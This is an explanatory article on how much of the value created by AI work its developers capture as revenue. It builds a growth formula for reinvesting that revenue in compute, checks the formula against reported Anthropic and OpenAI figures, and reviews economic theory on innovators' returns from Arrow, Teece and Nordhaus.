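# How much of the value created by AI its developers capture and can reinvest in compute

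## What it means to capture the value of AI work

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, answer customers' questions, review documents and do other work that people and businesses will pay for. The companies that build these systems receive only part of what the work is worth to its users. Chip makers and data centre owners take another part, businesses that use AI keep some, and some reaches consumers as lower prices. Economists use the term appropriability for the extent to which an innovator can turn the value of an innovation into its own income. AI developers spend much of their income on compute, the chips and data centres that train and run their models, so the share of value they capture affects how quickly they can build larger and more capable systems.

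### Following $100 through one transaction

Suppose a tax-preparation firm spends $100 of an employee's time on each return. An AI model can do that work equally well, so the firm would pay up to $100 for it. The model's developer charges $20 and spends $5 on compute for the job. For a while the firm charges customers the old fee and keeps the other $80. Then rival firms adopt AI and undercut it, so it lowers its fee by $50.

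| Who holds the $100 | Before the fee cut | After the fee cut |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of compute | $5 | $5 |
| Model developer, after paying for compute | $15 | $15 |
| Tax firm | $80 | $30 |
| The firm's customers | $0 | $50 |

The $100 is the value created, meaning the most that users would pay for the work AI does for them. Adding this up over all the tasks in a year gives the value created in dollars per year. The fee cut moves value from the firm to its customers but doesn't change the total, because the model still saves $100 of labour on each return. The measure counts only what the work is worth to its buyers, so it excludes any wages the employee loses.

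The $20 is the price, and to the developer it is revenue. Two ratios follow from it:

- Capture share = revenue ÷ value created = $20 ÷ $100 = 20%
- Gross margin = (revenue − cost of serving the customer) ÷ revenue = ($20 − $5) ÷ $20 = 75%

After paying for compute, the developer has $15, or 15% of the value created. People use "the developer's share" for both the 20% and the 15%, which causes confusion. The 20% is the capture share, and the 15% is a profit share because it counts only what remains after the cost of compute. Reinvestable revenue is the money left for research, training and more compute after the developer pays the cost of serving customers and all other running costs, such as sales staff and offices. The example has no other running costs, so reinvestable revenue is the full $15, but a real company would have less.

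A high gross margin does not imply a high capture share. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, described developers' economics in round numbers: a developer spends $10 on capacity to serve customers, earns $50 of revenue, and can put the profit into training. The gross margin is 80%, but the capture share depends on how much users would have paid for the work. It is 50% if they would have paid $100, and 5% if they would have paid $1,000.

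Consumer surplus is the most that buyers would have paid minus what they did pay. When the tax firm first buys the AI service, its surplus as the buyer is $80. Competition then passes $50 of that surplus on to households, assuming they would have kept paying the old fee.

The developer charges $20 rather than the $100 the firm would pay because the firm could switch to a competitor. As Garicano and Saa-Requejo write in *Three theses on AI value capture*, an essay on the industrial economics of AI, "Willingness to pay is not the price." If a second developer offers an equally good model for $22, the firm will pay no more than $22 for the first one, even though it would pay $100 to avoid losing AI altogether. The value created is measured against having no AI, while the price depends much more on how one model compares with the next.

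### The parties that divide the value

Several industries share the $5 that the developer spends on compute. Nvidia designs AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory that goes with them. These companies have their own suppliers, including ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Not all of the $5 is profit, because part of it pays for electricity, materials and construction.

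Data centre owners buy the chips, house and power them, and then use the capacity or rent it out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at that time. OpenAI rented much of it.

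Model developers train AI models and sell access to them. OpenAI and Anthropic are the largest companies that depend mainly on this business. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counted 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. It says a few companies still dominate the market because entering it is expensive.

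Deploying firms, such as the tax firm or a software company that builds an application on someone else's model, use the models in their own work or products. Consumers are last in the chain. They are either customers of deploying firms or direct subscribers to a chatbot. With no deploying firm in between, a direct subscriber keeps the whole difference between what the service is worth to them and what they pay for it.

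Some companies fill several of these roles. Google designs chips, owns data centres, trains models and uses them in its search engine. When one division of Google serves another, no customer pays a visible price, so outsiders have to estimate the developer's share. Meta develops its own models and owns a great deal of compute, but it has also been a large customer of Anthropic. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel mentioned a rumour that Meta at one point made up as much as 10% of Anthropic's business.

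### What developers do with compute

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Inference means running the trained model. The $5 in the example pays for inference.

Research takes up a large amount of compute as well, and accounts that divide everything into training and inference tend to hide it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe what happens before the run that produces a named model. Developers run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data (training material that models themselves write), test which ideas work, and train models that they never release. Patel's estimate for a leading developer, given on the Dwarkesh Podcast, is that 50% of compute goes to research, 10% to developing the models that come out of it, and 40% to inference. He illustrated the point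 with Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Its main training run used less than 200 megawatts of computing capacity for about two months, while the company had several gigawatts in all. (The industry often measures compute by the electric power it draws, and a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts.)

Inference brings in revenue only when a customer pays for it. Developers also run their models internally, to write research code or produce synthetic data, and a chip does much the same work in either case. The size of a developer's chip fleet is therefore a poor guide to how much of it earns money. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing is a better guide. It shows that most of the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes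 to R&D*). The share spent on serving customers is lower than Patel's 40%, though his figure is a rule of thumb for leading developers and the filing covers one company over six months.

The invented $5 out of $20 is close to these figures. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reported that all compute cost Anthropic 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If 40% of that compute served customers, serving them cost about 23% of revenue, compared with 25% in the example. If a third did, it cost about 19%.

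Companies record all of this spending as a cost. If the developer in the example spends its remaining $15 on research compute, it reports zero profit. American accounting rules generally require companies to charge research and development to the year in which they spend the money, because its returns are uncertain. In economic terms, the developer has invested $15 in a better product, much as a manufacturer invests in a factory, but an accountant would spread the factory's cost over its working life. Epoch AI's breakdown of the companies' spending also lists research compute as an operating expense.

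Two very different businesses can report the same net loss, and gross margin is what distinguishes them. Suppose one developer takes in $20, spends $5 on serving customers and $30 on research, and loses $15. Another takes in $20, spends $35 on serving customers, does no research, and also loses $15. The first could stop its research and show a profit, at least for a time. The second loses more with every customer it adds.

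Some research spending may be closer to maintenance than investment. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that competition pushes developers to put every dollar into the next training run merely to stay ahead, and they cite an estimate that the cost of training a leading model has risen about 2.4 times a year since 2016. In their view, a developer that stopped to collect its profits would soon lose its customers to rivals. Part of the $15 would then go toward keeping next year's revenue where it is. That part would still pay for compute and might produce a better model, but it might not necessarily increase revenue.

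### Why an AI takeoff needs someone to pay

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI capability, or AI-driven economic growth, accelerates sharply because AI takes over more of the work of improving or expanding AI. In some versions, this happens mainly through software, as AI systems discover better methods and get more out of existing chips. In the economic versions, AI does useful work, part of the resulting income goes into more chips, data centres and power plants, and the new capacity runs more AI. Someone has to buy the equipment in each round. If a household uses AI to save $50 on its tax return, the household is better off, but the developer cannot spend that $50 on chips.

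Developers can spend their AI revenue on compute and use it to produce more or better AI, which earns more revenue. This self-financing loop can run faster when developers capture a larger share of the value created as revenue. They can also buy compute with outside finance, which is money from sources other than AI revenue, such as share issues, loans, a parent company's other profits or public funds.

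The software and economic versions are connected through the research budget, since AI systems that look for better methods need compute for their experiments. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing, Mowshowitz (2026) reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, or AI that helps build better AI. Patel went further on the Dwarkesh Podcast, arguing that the only reason for a developer to run so much inference for customers is that the income lets it enlarge its training fleet. He expects the leading developers to give a falling share of their compute to customers even as each megawatt that serves customers earns more. This is a forecast, and shareholders may want dividends instead, but it shows how closely selling AI has become tied to improving it.

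### Creating, receiving and reinvesting value

Writers on AI often run together how much value AI creates, who receives it, and who reinvests it. The amounts can move independently.

Suppose a price war cuts the charge for the tax return from $20 to $6. The model still does the same work and creates $100 of value, but the developer's capture share falls to 6%, and after paying for compute it has $1 to reinvest instead of $15. Developers may therefore be unable to pay for trillions of dollars' worth of compute even if a forecast that AI will soon do trillions of dollars' worth of work is right.

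Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that most of the value today goes to users. His main example was the trading firm Jane Street, which he thinks makes far more from the models than Anthropic makes in profit by selling to it. He gave no figures, and Jane Street sponsors the podcast. His comparison is also with Anthropic's profit, so it is relevant to the profit share but provides little evidence about the capture share. Garicano and Saa-Requejo similarly expect the surplus to go to hardware suppliers and the organisations that use AI rather than to developers, because customers can easily switch models but developers cannot easily switch suppliers.

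The developer does not control what others do with the value they receive, and only some of their choices add to the stock of compute. The households in the example might spend their $50 on groceries, or save it with a bank that lends to a builder of data centres. The tax firm might pay its $30 to its owners or buy more AI services. A chip maker can build a factory or buy back its own shares.

A developer can also get compute before it earns the revenue to pay for it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to a company set up to buy AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The chips are part of a larger building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Anthropic did not need the money to buy the chips upfront, but it has to make the lease payments from later revenue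 or further outside finance. The lenders are therefore in effect betting on how much of the value of AI work Anthropic will capture over those five years.

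## How the capture share sets the speed of a self-financing loop

To add chips, a developer has to earn more than it pays for the ones it already leases. Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation." A formula with four terms, including the capture share, gives the speed of that cycle.

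### The growth formula

Assume for now that a developer rents all its compute by the year, has no other costs, and spends all its revenue on next year's compute. Four quantities then matter:

- v, the value that each megawatt serving customers creates in a year
- u, the share of the developer's compute that serves customers
- k, the capture share
- c, the yearly cost of a megawatt

If the developer has C megawatts this year, u × C of them serve customers and create v × u × C dollars of value. The developer captures k × v × u × C of this as revenue. At c dollars each, that revenue rents k × v × u × C ÷ c megawatts next year. Dividing by this year's C gives the growth factor:

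Growth factor = k × v × u ÷ c

A factor of 2 means that the developer can afford twice as much compute next year, and a factor of 1 means that it can only keep what it has. Revenue has to pay for the entire stock again each year, because last year's rent bought only last year's use. Setting the factor to 1 and solving for k gives the break-even capture share:

Break-even capture share = c ÷ (u × v)

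Most of the numbers in this example are Dylan Patel's estimates from the Dwarkesh Podcast. He put the cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, and said Anthropic's revenue had gone as high as $50 million per megawatt. The example uses the middle of his cost range, $12.5 million, and his figure of 40% of compute serving customers. Nobody has measured v, so the example assumes $200 million, which is two million tasks a year at the $100 each that the tax firm would have paid. A developer that earns $50 million from such a megawatt has a capture share of 25%, and its growth factor is 0.25 × 200 × 0.4 ÷ 12.5 = 1.6.

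| Capture share | Revenue per megawatt serving customers | Growth factor | 1,000 megawatts after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | $25 million | 0.8 | 510 |
| 15.6% (break-even) | $31 million | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 25% | $50 million | 1.6 | 4,100 |
| 47% | $94 million | 3.0 | 27,000 |
| 50% | $100 million | 3.2 | 33,000 |

Doubling the capture share from 25% to 50% doubles the compute the developer can afford after one year and multiplies it by eight after three. At 12.5%, the loop shrinks even though customers still pay twice what it costs to serve them (a 50% gross margin), because 60% of the developer's compute brings in no revenue and the gross profit doesn't cover its cost.

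The result is fairly sensitive to the cost of compute. With a 25% share, the growth factor is 2.0 at $10 million per megawatt and 1.3 at $15 million. That increase in cost raises the break-even share from 12.5% to about 19%. Developers have recently paid more than $15 million per megawatt for some capacity, and at $25 million the growth factor would drop to 0.8.

### Checking the example against reported revenue

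Patel's $50 million could mean revenue per megawatt of all the developer's compute, or only of the compute that serves customers. The example uses the second meaning because the $10 in his $10-to-$50 illustration paid for inference capacity alone. He was less clear elsewhere, describing his guess of $70 million to $80 million for the end of 2027 as "blended across the company."

Anthropic's revenue suggests that Patel's figure of $50 million per megawatt applies only to compute that serves customers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported revenue of $16,956 million for the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion a year. Patel puts the company's compute at a little under 2 gigawatts in January and above 5 by December, so it probably had 3.5 to 4 gigawatts in the middle of that quarter. Anthropic therefore earned $17 million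 to $19 million a year per megawatt of all compute. If 40% of the compute served customers, each of those megawatts earned $42 million to $48 million, which is close to Patel's figure. If Anthropic had earned $50 million on every megawatt, its revenue would have been at least $175 billion a year.

Anthropic's spending is consistent with this. The compute bill that Downing described was $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, and less than a third of it went to serving customers. Revenue was $16.3 billion, so Anthropic earned more than $5 for each dollar it spent on compute to serve customers. The example uses a slightly more cautious figure of $4.

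These checks support the product of k and v, which is revenue per megawatt serving customers. They do not say how much of the value that revenue represents. The same $50 million fits very different capture shares:

| Assumed v | Capture share at $50 million of revenue | Break-even capture share | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 50% | 31% | 1.6 |
| $200 million | 25% | 16% | 1.6 |
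| $400 million | 12.5% | 8% | 1.6 |

The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, offered a rough way to estimate v. If a gigawatt could do the work of a million white-collar employees who each earn $100,000, it would create $100 billion a year, or $100 million per megawatt. He thought this figure was surprisingly low, and expected several times as much from AI that could do any job. If Dylan Patel is right about the $50 million and right that users keep most of the value, v must already be above $100 million. Neither man's numbers give an upper limit on v.

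The growth factor can be calculated without knowing v, because k × v × u ÷ c equals revenue divided by the total cost of compute. Anthropic tracks this ratio. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter on $5.6 billion of compute, a ratio of just over 2. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, gives 1.72 for the third quarter, when Anthropic rented a lot of expensive short-term capacity. Patel's rounder numbers give 1.6.

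### Other costs and outside finance

If other running costs take a fraction o of revenue, only (1 − o) of it is available for compute. Outside finance of F dollars a year adds to the budget:

Growth factor = (1 − o) × k × v × u ÷ c + F ÷ (c × C)

Break-even capture share = (c − F ÷ C) ÷ ((1 − o) × u × v)

Anthropic's figures suggest a rough value for o. Its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 15%, before stock-based pay and charges for a programme that matches employees' donations (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Compute took another 58% of revenue, which leaves about 27% for everything else. The same subtraction gives about 33% for the second quarter.

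With o at 30%, a 25% capture share gives the developer in the example a growth factor of 1.12 instead of 1.6. The break-even share rises from 16% to 22%, and the developer would need a 67% share to triple its compute every year without outside finance. By the same calculation, Anthropic's revenue could have paid for about 39% more compute than it used in the second quarter and 26% more in the third, at the average price it was paying.

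Suppose the developer has 1,000 megawatts. At a 25% share it earns $20 billion and has $14 billion left for compute, enough to rent 1,120 megawatts. Tripling to 3,000 megawatts would cost $37.5 billion, so it needs $23.5 billion from outside. To triple again the next year, it would need three times as much outside money, because the gap grows in proportion to its compute. At a 12.5% share the developer has only $7 billion left. If investors give it $5.5 billion every year, it can keep its 1,000 megawatts indefinitely but can't grow.

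OpenAI's early growth shows how much outside finance can matter. Friar gives its compute as 0.2, 0.6 and about 1.9 gigawatts for 2023, 2024 and 2025, and its annualised revenue as $2 billion, $6 billion and more than $20 billion. Revenue was about $10 million per megawatt of total compute in each year. If compute cost the same then as Patel says it does now, the growth factor from revenue alone was between 0.7 and 1, before any other costs. But OpenAI's compute roughly tripled each year, so investors' money must have covered a large part of the difference.

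Friar also concludes from the same numbers that compute was holding revenue back and that more compute would have brought in more customers. That may be true, but compute and revenue would also move together if OpenAI bought compute in proportion to the demand it expected.

### Gross margin and the split between customers and research

In *We are near the end of the exponential*, a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei described a simplified AI developer whose only cost is compute. It spends $100 billion a year, half on serving customers and half on training. The half that serves customers supports $150 billion of revenue, so the developer makes a $50 billion profit. Amodei stressed that the numbers were not exact.

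Amodei's firm has a growth factor of 150 ÷ 100 = 1.5, close to the 1.6 in the example. It uses more of its compute for customers (50% rather than 40%) but earns less per dollar of that compute ($3 rather than $4).

The formula becomes easier to compare with company accounts when gross margin, m, replaces k and v. If compute is the only cost of serving customers, each dollar of revenue costs 1 − m dollars to serve, and

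Growth factor = u ÷ (1 − m)

For Amodei's firm, m is two-thirds, so the factor is 0.5 ÷ 0.333 = 1.5. For the example, m is 75%, so the factor is 0.4 ÷ 0.25 = 1.6. The loop breaks even when u equals 1 − m, or equivalently when the share of compute used for research equals the gross margin. Amodei expects developers to settle at a research share somewhat below their gross margin, so he regards the underlying business as profitable.

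Margins have changed quickly enough to move a developer across this line. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38% to more than 70% in the first months of 2026. If 40% of compute serves customers, that would raise the growth factor from 0.65 to at least 1.3. The estimate comes from Dylan Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, so it is not independent of the numbers he gave on the podcast.

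Because the formula holds v fixed, a higher u always gives faster growth, and growth is fastest when all compute serves customers. But Amodei, like Garicano and Saa-Requejo, expects a developer that stopped training to lose its customers. He adds that a developer that stopped serving customers would have no revenue and could not raise money or sign compute deals. He thinks the balance lies somewhere in the middle and used 50% for convenience.

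If u falls, as Dylan Patel expects, the loop can keep its speed only if revenue per megawatt rises. A developer whose revenue rose from $50 million to $70 million per megawatt serving customers could cut u from 40% to 29% and still have a growth factor of 1.6. But it would give up a lot of income. Dwarkesh Patel calculated that if each gigawatt could earn $100 billion a year, a developer with 20 gigawatts would forgo $200 billion a year by moving another 10% of its compute to training. He wondered whether shareholders would accept that.

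### Price, volume and scarce compute

A price cut lowers the capture share, but it can also change how much work the AI does. Suppose a megawatt of compute can do two million tasks a year. At $25 a task, customers buy one million tasks worth $100 each, and half the capacity sits idle. The developer earns $25 million on $100 million of value, a capture share of 25%. If it halves the price to $12.50, customers buy another million tasks, worth $20 each, that were not worth buying at $25. Revenue is still $25 million and the value created rises to $120 million, so the capture share falls to 21%, but the growth factor does not change.

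Now suppose the megawatt was already running at full capacity, with two million tasks worth $100 each. Halving the price cannot raise volume, because there is no spare compute. Revenue falls from $50 million to $25 million, and customers keep the other $25 million. The capture share drops from 25% to 12.5%, and the growth factor falls from 1.6 to 0.8.

According to Nishball and colleagues, developers spent much of 2026 nearer to the second case. They argued in May that no single leading developer had enough compute to serve the whole market, so those with the best models could charge according to the value of the work rather than undercut each other. They pointed out that Anthropic was already turning away some demand, for instance by putting its coding tool behind a subscription of $100 or more a month.

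Prices have still fallen. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% and that of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. To bring in the same revenue as before, Luna has to sell five times as much and Terra a quarter more. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) defends the cuts by arguing that cheaper AI makes more work worth doing, and also reports a 20% reduction in the cost of serving its models. That saving lets the same compute produce a quarter more output, which would exactly offset Terra's price cut but very little of Luna's. Unless OpenAI found larger savings on Luna, revenue per dollar of compute on that model fell by about three-quarters.

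Anthropic's experience was milder. Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, as Nolan reported, but total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion because customers used the models more. It is hard to tell how much of the extra use came from lower prices, because Anthropic was also adding compute and releasing better models.

A developer can also cut its list price and still earn more per unit. In late 2025 Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by two-thirds. Nishball and colleagues estimate that its margins on Opus rose anyway, because better software and newer chips had made the models much cheaper to run. Average revenue per token (the small pieces of text that developers charge for) also rose, as customers switched from the cheaper Sonnet models to Opus.

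### Better models and cheaper hardware

Better models raise v, because a megawatt that could once be used only to draft emails can now be used to write software. If the capture share holds steady, revenue per megawatt and the growth factor rise in proportion. Better chips also help. Patel says new chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. Nishball and colleagues put the capital cost of Nvidia's systems at $37.40 per watt for one generation and $38.10 for the next, which does more than twice as much work per watt. A megawatt therefore costs about the same but does more work, which raises v. If we measured compute in calculations instead of megawatts, the improvement would lower c.

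The developer's benefit is smaller than the performance gain if rivals buy the same chips. Every developer can produce more output per megawatt, and the price of that output falls unless customers have enough additional work worth paying for. Each megawatt then creates more value, but the capture share declines.

Megawatts therefore understate the loop's growth. A developer that breaks even and replaces its old chips with ones that do twice the work per watt doubles its computing power without using more megawatts.

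### Why halving the money does not halve progress

More revenue buys more research compute, but research has diminishing returns. Amodei describes them as logarithmic, so multiplying compute by the same factor always produces the same improvement. If a tenfold increase in research compute counts as one step of progress, doubling it adds 0.3 of a step and halving it subtracts the same amount. This is why he thinks a developer would gain little by raising the research share of its compute from 50% to 70%. It would have 1.4 times the research compute, adding 0.15 of a step, and might do better to spend the $20 billion on serving customers or hiring engineers.

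Dwarkesh Patel was not convinced, arguing that if AI systems become capable researchers, another batch of them could be worth a great deal even with diminishing returns. The logarithmic rule describes how models have improved with compute so far, and it may not hold once AI does most of the research.

If the rule holds, a one-off loss of money matters much less than a permanently low capture share. A developer that loses half its research compute once, and then grows by 1.6 times a year, recovers in about a year and a half. Halving the capture share halves the factor by which its compute grows each year, so after five years it has 1/32 of the compute it would otherwise have had, which puts it 1.5 steps of progress behind. Improvements in research methods could make up some of that difference, since not all of them depend on having more compute.

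### Timing and supply

In the formula, this year's revenue pays for next year's compute. In practice, developers order ahead and pay later, so their orders depend on the revenue they expect when the bills arrive. Anthropic's compute bill rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to about $9.9 billion in the third. Its second-quarter revenue, after other running costs, would have covered less than $8 billion of that. It could pay the full bill because its revenue was also growing.

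Ordering compute ahead lets a developer grow faster than the formula allows, but the developer has to guess future demand because, according to Amodei, data centres take a year or two to build. In his example, a company that expects $1 trillion of revenue commits to spending that much a year on compute, and goes bankrupt if revenue turns out to be $800 billion. He said this was why Anthropic would not buy compute on the assumption that its revenue would keep growing tenfold a year. Anthropic has still made very large commitments, and Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, judges that its annual revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for them.

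Even a developer with enough money may not find enough chips. Patel expects the world to add about 30 gigawatts of AI compute in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028. If OpenAI and Anthropic each tripled every year from about 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026, together they would need 108 gigawatts two years later, which is more than four-fifths of everything added in 2027 and 2028. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* argues that the leading developers have so far outgrown the industry by taking a larger share of its output, and that as this share rises, their growth will depend more on total production. Once total production is the limit, a higher capture share mainly helps one developer outbid another, and raises c for both.

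### A low share and a falling share

A low capture share does not necessarily stop the loop, because 12.5% of a growing amount can eventually pay for rapid growth if AI keeps improving. A share that falls as AI improves is more damaging, even if it starts higher. The table compares two developers that each begin with 1,000 megawatts. For both, v starts at $200 million and rises by half each year, u and c stay as in the first example, and there are no other costs. One developer always captures 12.5%, while the other starts at 25% and its share halves every year.

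| Year | v | Constant share | Growth factor | Megawatts afterwards | Falling share | Growth factor | Megawatts afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 million | 12.5% | 0.8 | 800 | 25% | 1.6 | 1,600 |
| 2 | $300 million | 12.5% | 1.2 | 960 | 12.5% | 1.2 | 1,920 |
| 3 | $450 million | 12.5% | 1.8 | 1,730 | 6.3% | 0.9 | 1,730 |
| 4 | $675 million | 12.5% | 2.7 | 4,670 | 3.1% | 0.7 | 1,170 |

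The first developer needs outside finance, or patience, to get through the first year, after which its loop speeds up. The second looks far healthier at the start, but within three years it can no longer afford its existing compute, even though its AI creates more value than ever. With u and c fixed, the growth factor rises only if v grows faster than k shrinks, that is, only if revenue per megawatt serving customers rises.

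The evidence on this covers only a few years and is mixed. OpenAI's revenue per megawatt of all compute stayed at about $10 million from 2023 to 2025, while its models improved greatly. If v rose over those years, then either the capture share fell or OpenAI used a smaller part of its compute for paying customers, and we can't tell which from Friar's figures. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning $17 million to $19 million on the same measure. Patel and his colleagues had earlier reported that its inference margins nearly doubled within a few months.

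## How much innovators have captured in the past

AI revenue goes back only a few years, but economists have studied for decades how much inventors earn from their inventions. They start from the idea that an invention is information, which is hard to sell. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave two reasons. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they know it, and by then they have it for free. Anyone who does buy it can reproduce it at little or no cost, which ends the inventor's monopoly.

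Patents solve only part of this problem. Arrow's example was a metal that turns out to resist high heat. To collect the full value of this finding, its discoverer would have to charge everyone who uses the metal for that reason, and also any inventor who tests related metals because of it. The law cannot sharply define which uses the discoverer may charge for. Using information also tends to reveal it, and employees take it with them to new jobs. Without legal protection, inventors can keep a monopoly only by using the information themselves, and Arrow noted that others may be better placed to exploit it.

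Most leading AI developers have taken roughly this last route. They keep a model's parameters private and sell the work the model does. Customers can try the model before they commit to it, and they receive its answers but not its parameters. This avoids much of Arrow's problem for the model itself, but not for the ideas used to build it.

### Who profits when rivals can copy

*Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece's revision of his 1986 paper, uses three conditions to explain why some inventors profit from ideas that are easy to copy while others lose all the profit to imitators.

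The first factor is how well the law and the nature of the technology protect the invention. Coca-Cola can keep its syrup formula secret, but the inventor of a mathematical method such as the simplex algorithm can hardly stop others from using it. The second factor is whether the industry has settled on a dominant design. Until it does, firms compete on design and an imitator's version may become the standard, and afterwards they compete more on price.

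The third is who owns the complementary assets, the things needed to turn an invention into sales, such as factories, distribution and repair services. Generic assets, like the equipment in a running-shoe factory, suit many products and are easy to hire, but specialised assets are harder to get. Heart pacemakers were easy to imitate, so success went to the firms with the best access to specialised marketing. Teece thought that if anyone could copy an invention and one firm controlled a specialised asset it needed, that firm could take all the profit.

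In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj applied these conditions to AI and found that patents protect models poorly. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017, and patent offices often reject software ideas as too abstract. Secrecy works better, because developers can hide their parameters and training data, and much of the skill of training a model comes from experience and isn't in textbooks. They judged that the leading firms were fairly well protected, but expected the protection to weaken as engineers changed jobs.

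A leak in 2023 tested how much secrecy matters. Someone posted the parameters of Meta's Llama model online about a week after Meta began taking requests for access. This gave outsiders a good model, but not the means to train its successor. By the end of that year, 30% of the new language models from startups and academic groups were based on Llama or its direct descendants, but people kept adopting the private models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

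On the second condition, Azoulay and colleagues thought the transformer was probably the dominant design, though a better one could still replace it. If they are right, Teece's theory implies that price and complementary assets now matter more. They listed six such assets, and the last column of the table applies their list to specialist developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Asset | Why it matters | Position of a specialist developer |
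|---|---|---|
| Compute for training | Each new model needs a large, well-run system | Rents much of it from larger companies |
| Ability to serve customers | Models must run reliably and reach users | Has its own service, but rivals own browsers and messaging apps |
| Safety and governance | Customers and regulators want assurance | Strong, and strict rules would raise costs for newcomers |
| Benchmarks | Tests direct and demonstrate progress | Weak protection, because academics build many of them |
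| Training data | Private data can set a model apart | Can pay for licences, as can other rich firms |
| Feedback from users | Corrections can improve the next model | Strong if the effect is large, which is uncertain |

Azoulay and colleagues predicted that a few large firms would control these assets and leave newcomers to build applications. That would be good for Google, which has most of these assets, but a developer that rents its compute is more exposed. Compute doesn't fit Teece's theory neatly. It is a fairly generic asset, because the same chips can run anyone's models, and Teece assumed that firms could easily get more of a generic asset. When chips are scarce they cannot, and the chips' owners gain the bargaining power that he expected only owners of specialised assets to have.

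The economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone can identify the decisive assets this early. He recalls that in the 1990s he and many others expected the telephone companies to win the internet economy because they owned the lines into people's homes. Google, which did not exist when the debate began, won instead by solving the problem of finding things online. Teece cited IBM as a success, writing that it might have "irreversibly eclipsed Apple" in personal computers, but IBM sold its PC business in 2005. Teece's conditions seem more useful for explaining who won than for predicting who will.

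### Nordhaus's estimate

The best-known figure for the share of value that innovators capture is 2.2%, from *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004). Schumpeterian profits are profits from innovation above the normal return that investors need for their money and risk.

Suppose a product costs $100 to make and competition keeps its price at $100. An innovator finds a way to make it for $90. If C₀ is the old cost, C₁ the new cost and α the fraction of the saving that the innovator keeps, the new price is:

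P₁ = C₁ + α × (C₀ − C₁)

If α is 7%, the price is $90.70, so the innovator keeps 70 cents of the $10 saving and buyers get $9.30. The innovator's share then shrinks as patents expire and rivals catch up. Nordhaus assumed that it decays at a constant rate λ, so after θ years the innovator keeps α × e^(−λθ) of the saving. If λ is 20% a year, an initial share of 7% falls to 2.6% after five years and 0.9% after ten.

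In an industry with a steady stream of such innovations and productivity growth of h a year, the extra profit margin over cost settles at:

μ = α × h ÷ (λ − h)

Nordhaus could not observe the savings from each innovation, so he inferred α from official data on the whole US non-farm business sector from 1948 to 2001. If innovators keep much of what they save, prices fall more slowly than costs, and profit margins should be higher when productivity grows faster. If buyers get everything, margins should not respond. He measured the margin as income from property divided by total costs, and productivity as output relative to labour and capital combined. He then estimated:

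μ(t) = γ₀ + γ₁ × h(t) + ε(t)

γ₀ is the part of the margin unrelated to productivity growth, γ₁ is how much the margin responds to productivity growth, and ε is random variation. In one version, each extra percentage point of productivity growth was associated with 0.39 points more margin. When h is small, the margin formula implies that γ₁ is roughly α ÷ λ, so α is about 0.39 × 20%, or 7.8%. Eight versions of the calculation gave values of α from 5.9% to 10.4%, and Nordhaus took 7% as his central estimate.

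This is the share in an innovation's first year. Society keeps the cost saving long after the innovator's advantage has gone, so the lifetime share is lower. Nordhaus assumed that the economy grows at 3% a year (g) and discounted future profits at 10% (r). A standard present-value calculation then gives:

Lifetime share = α × (r − g) ÷ (r − g + λ)

An α of 7% gives 1.8%, and the 8.3% average of the eight versions gives the 2.2% that Nordhaus reported. The difference is small compared with his range of 1.3% to 3.3%.

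### How reliable the estimate is

Nordhaus assumed the decay rate, basing it on how long firms keep renewing their patents. He noted that other estimates of how fast research loses its value run from 10% to 25% a year. He also tried to fit a version of the model that tracks how margins change over time, but the results made no sense, and some decay rates were negative. He blamed the business cycle, which moves productivity and profits together.

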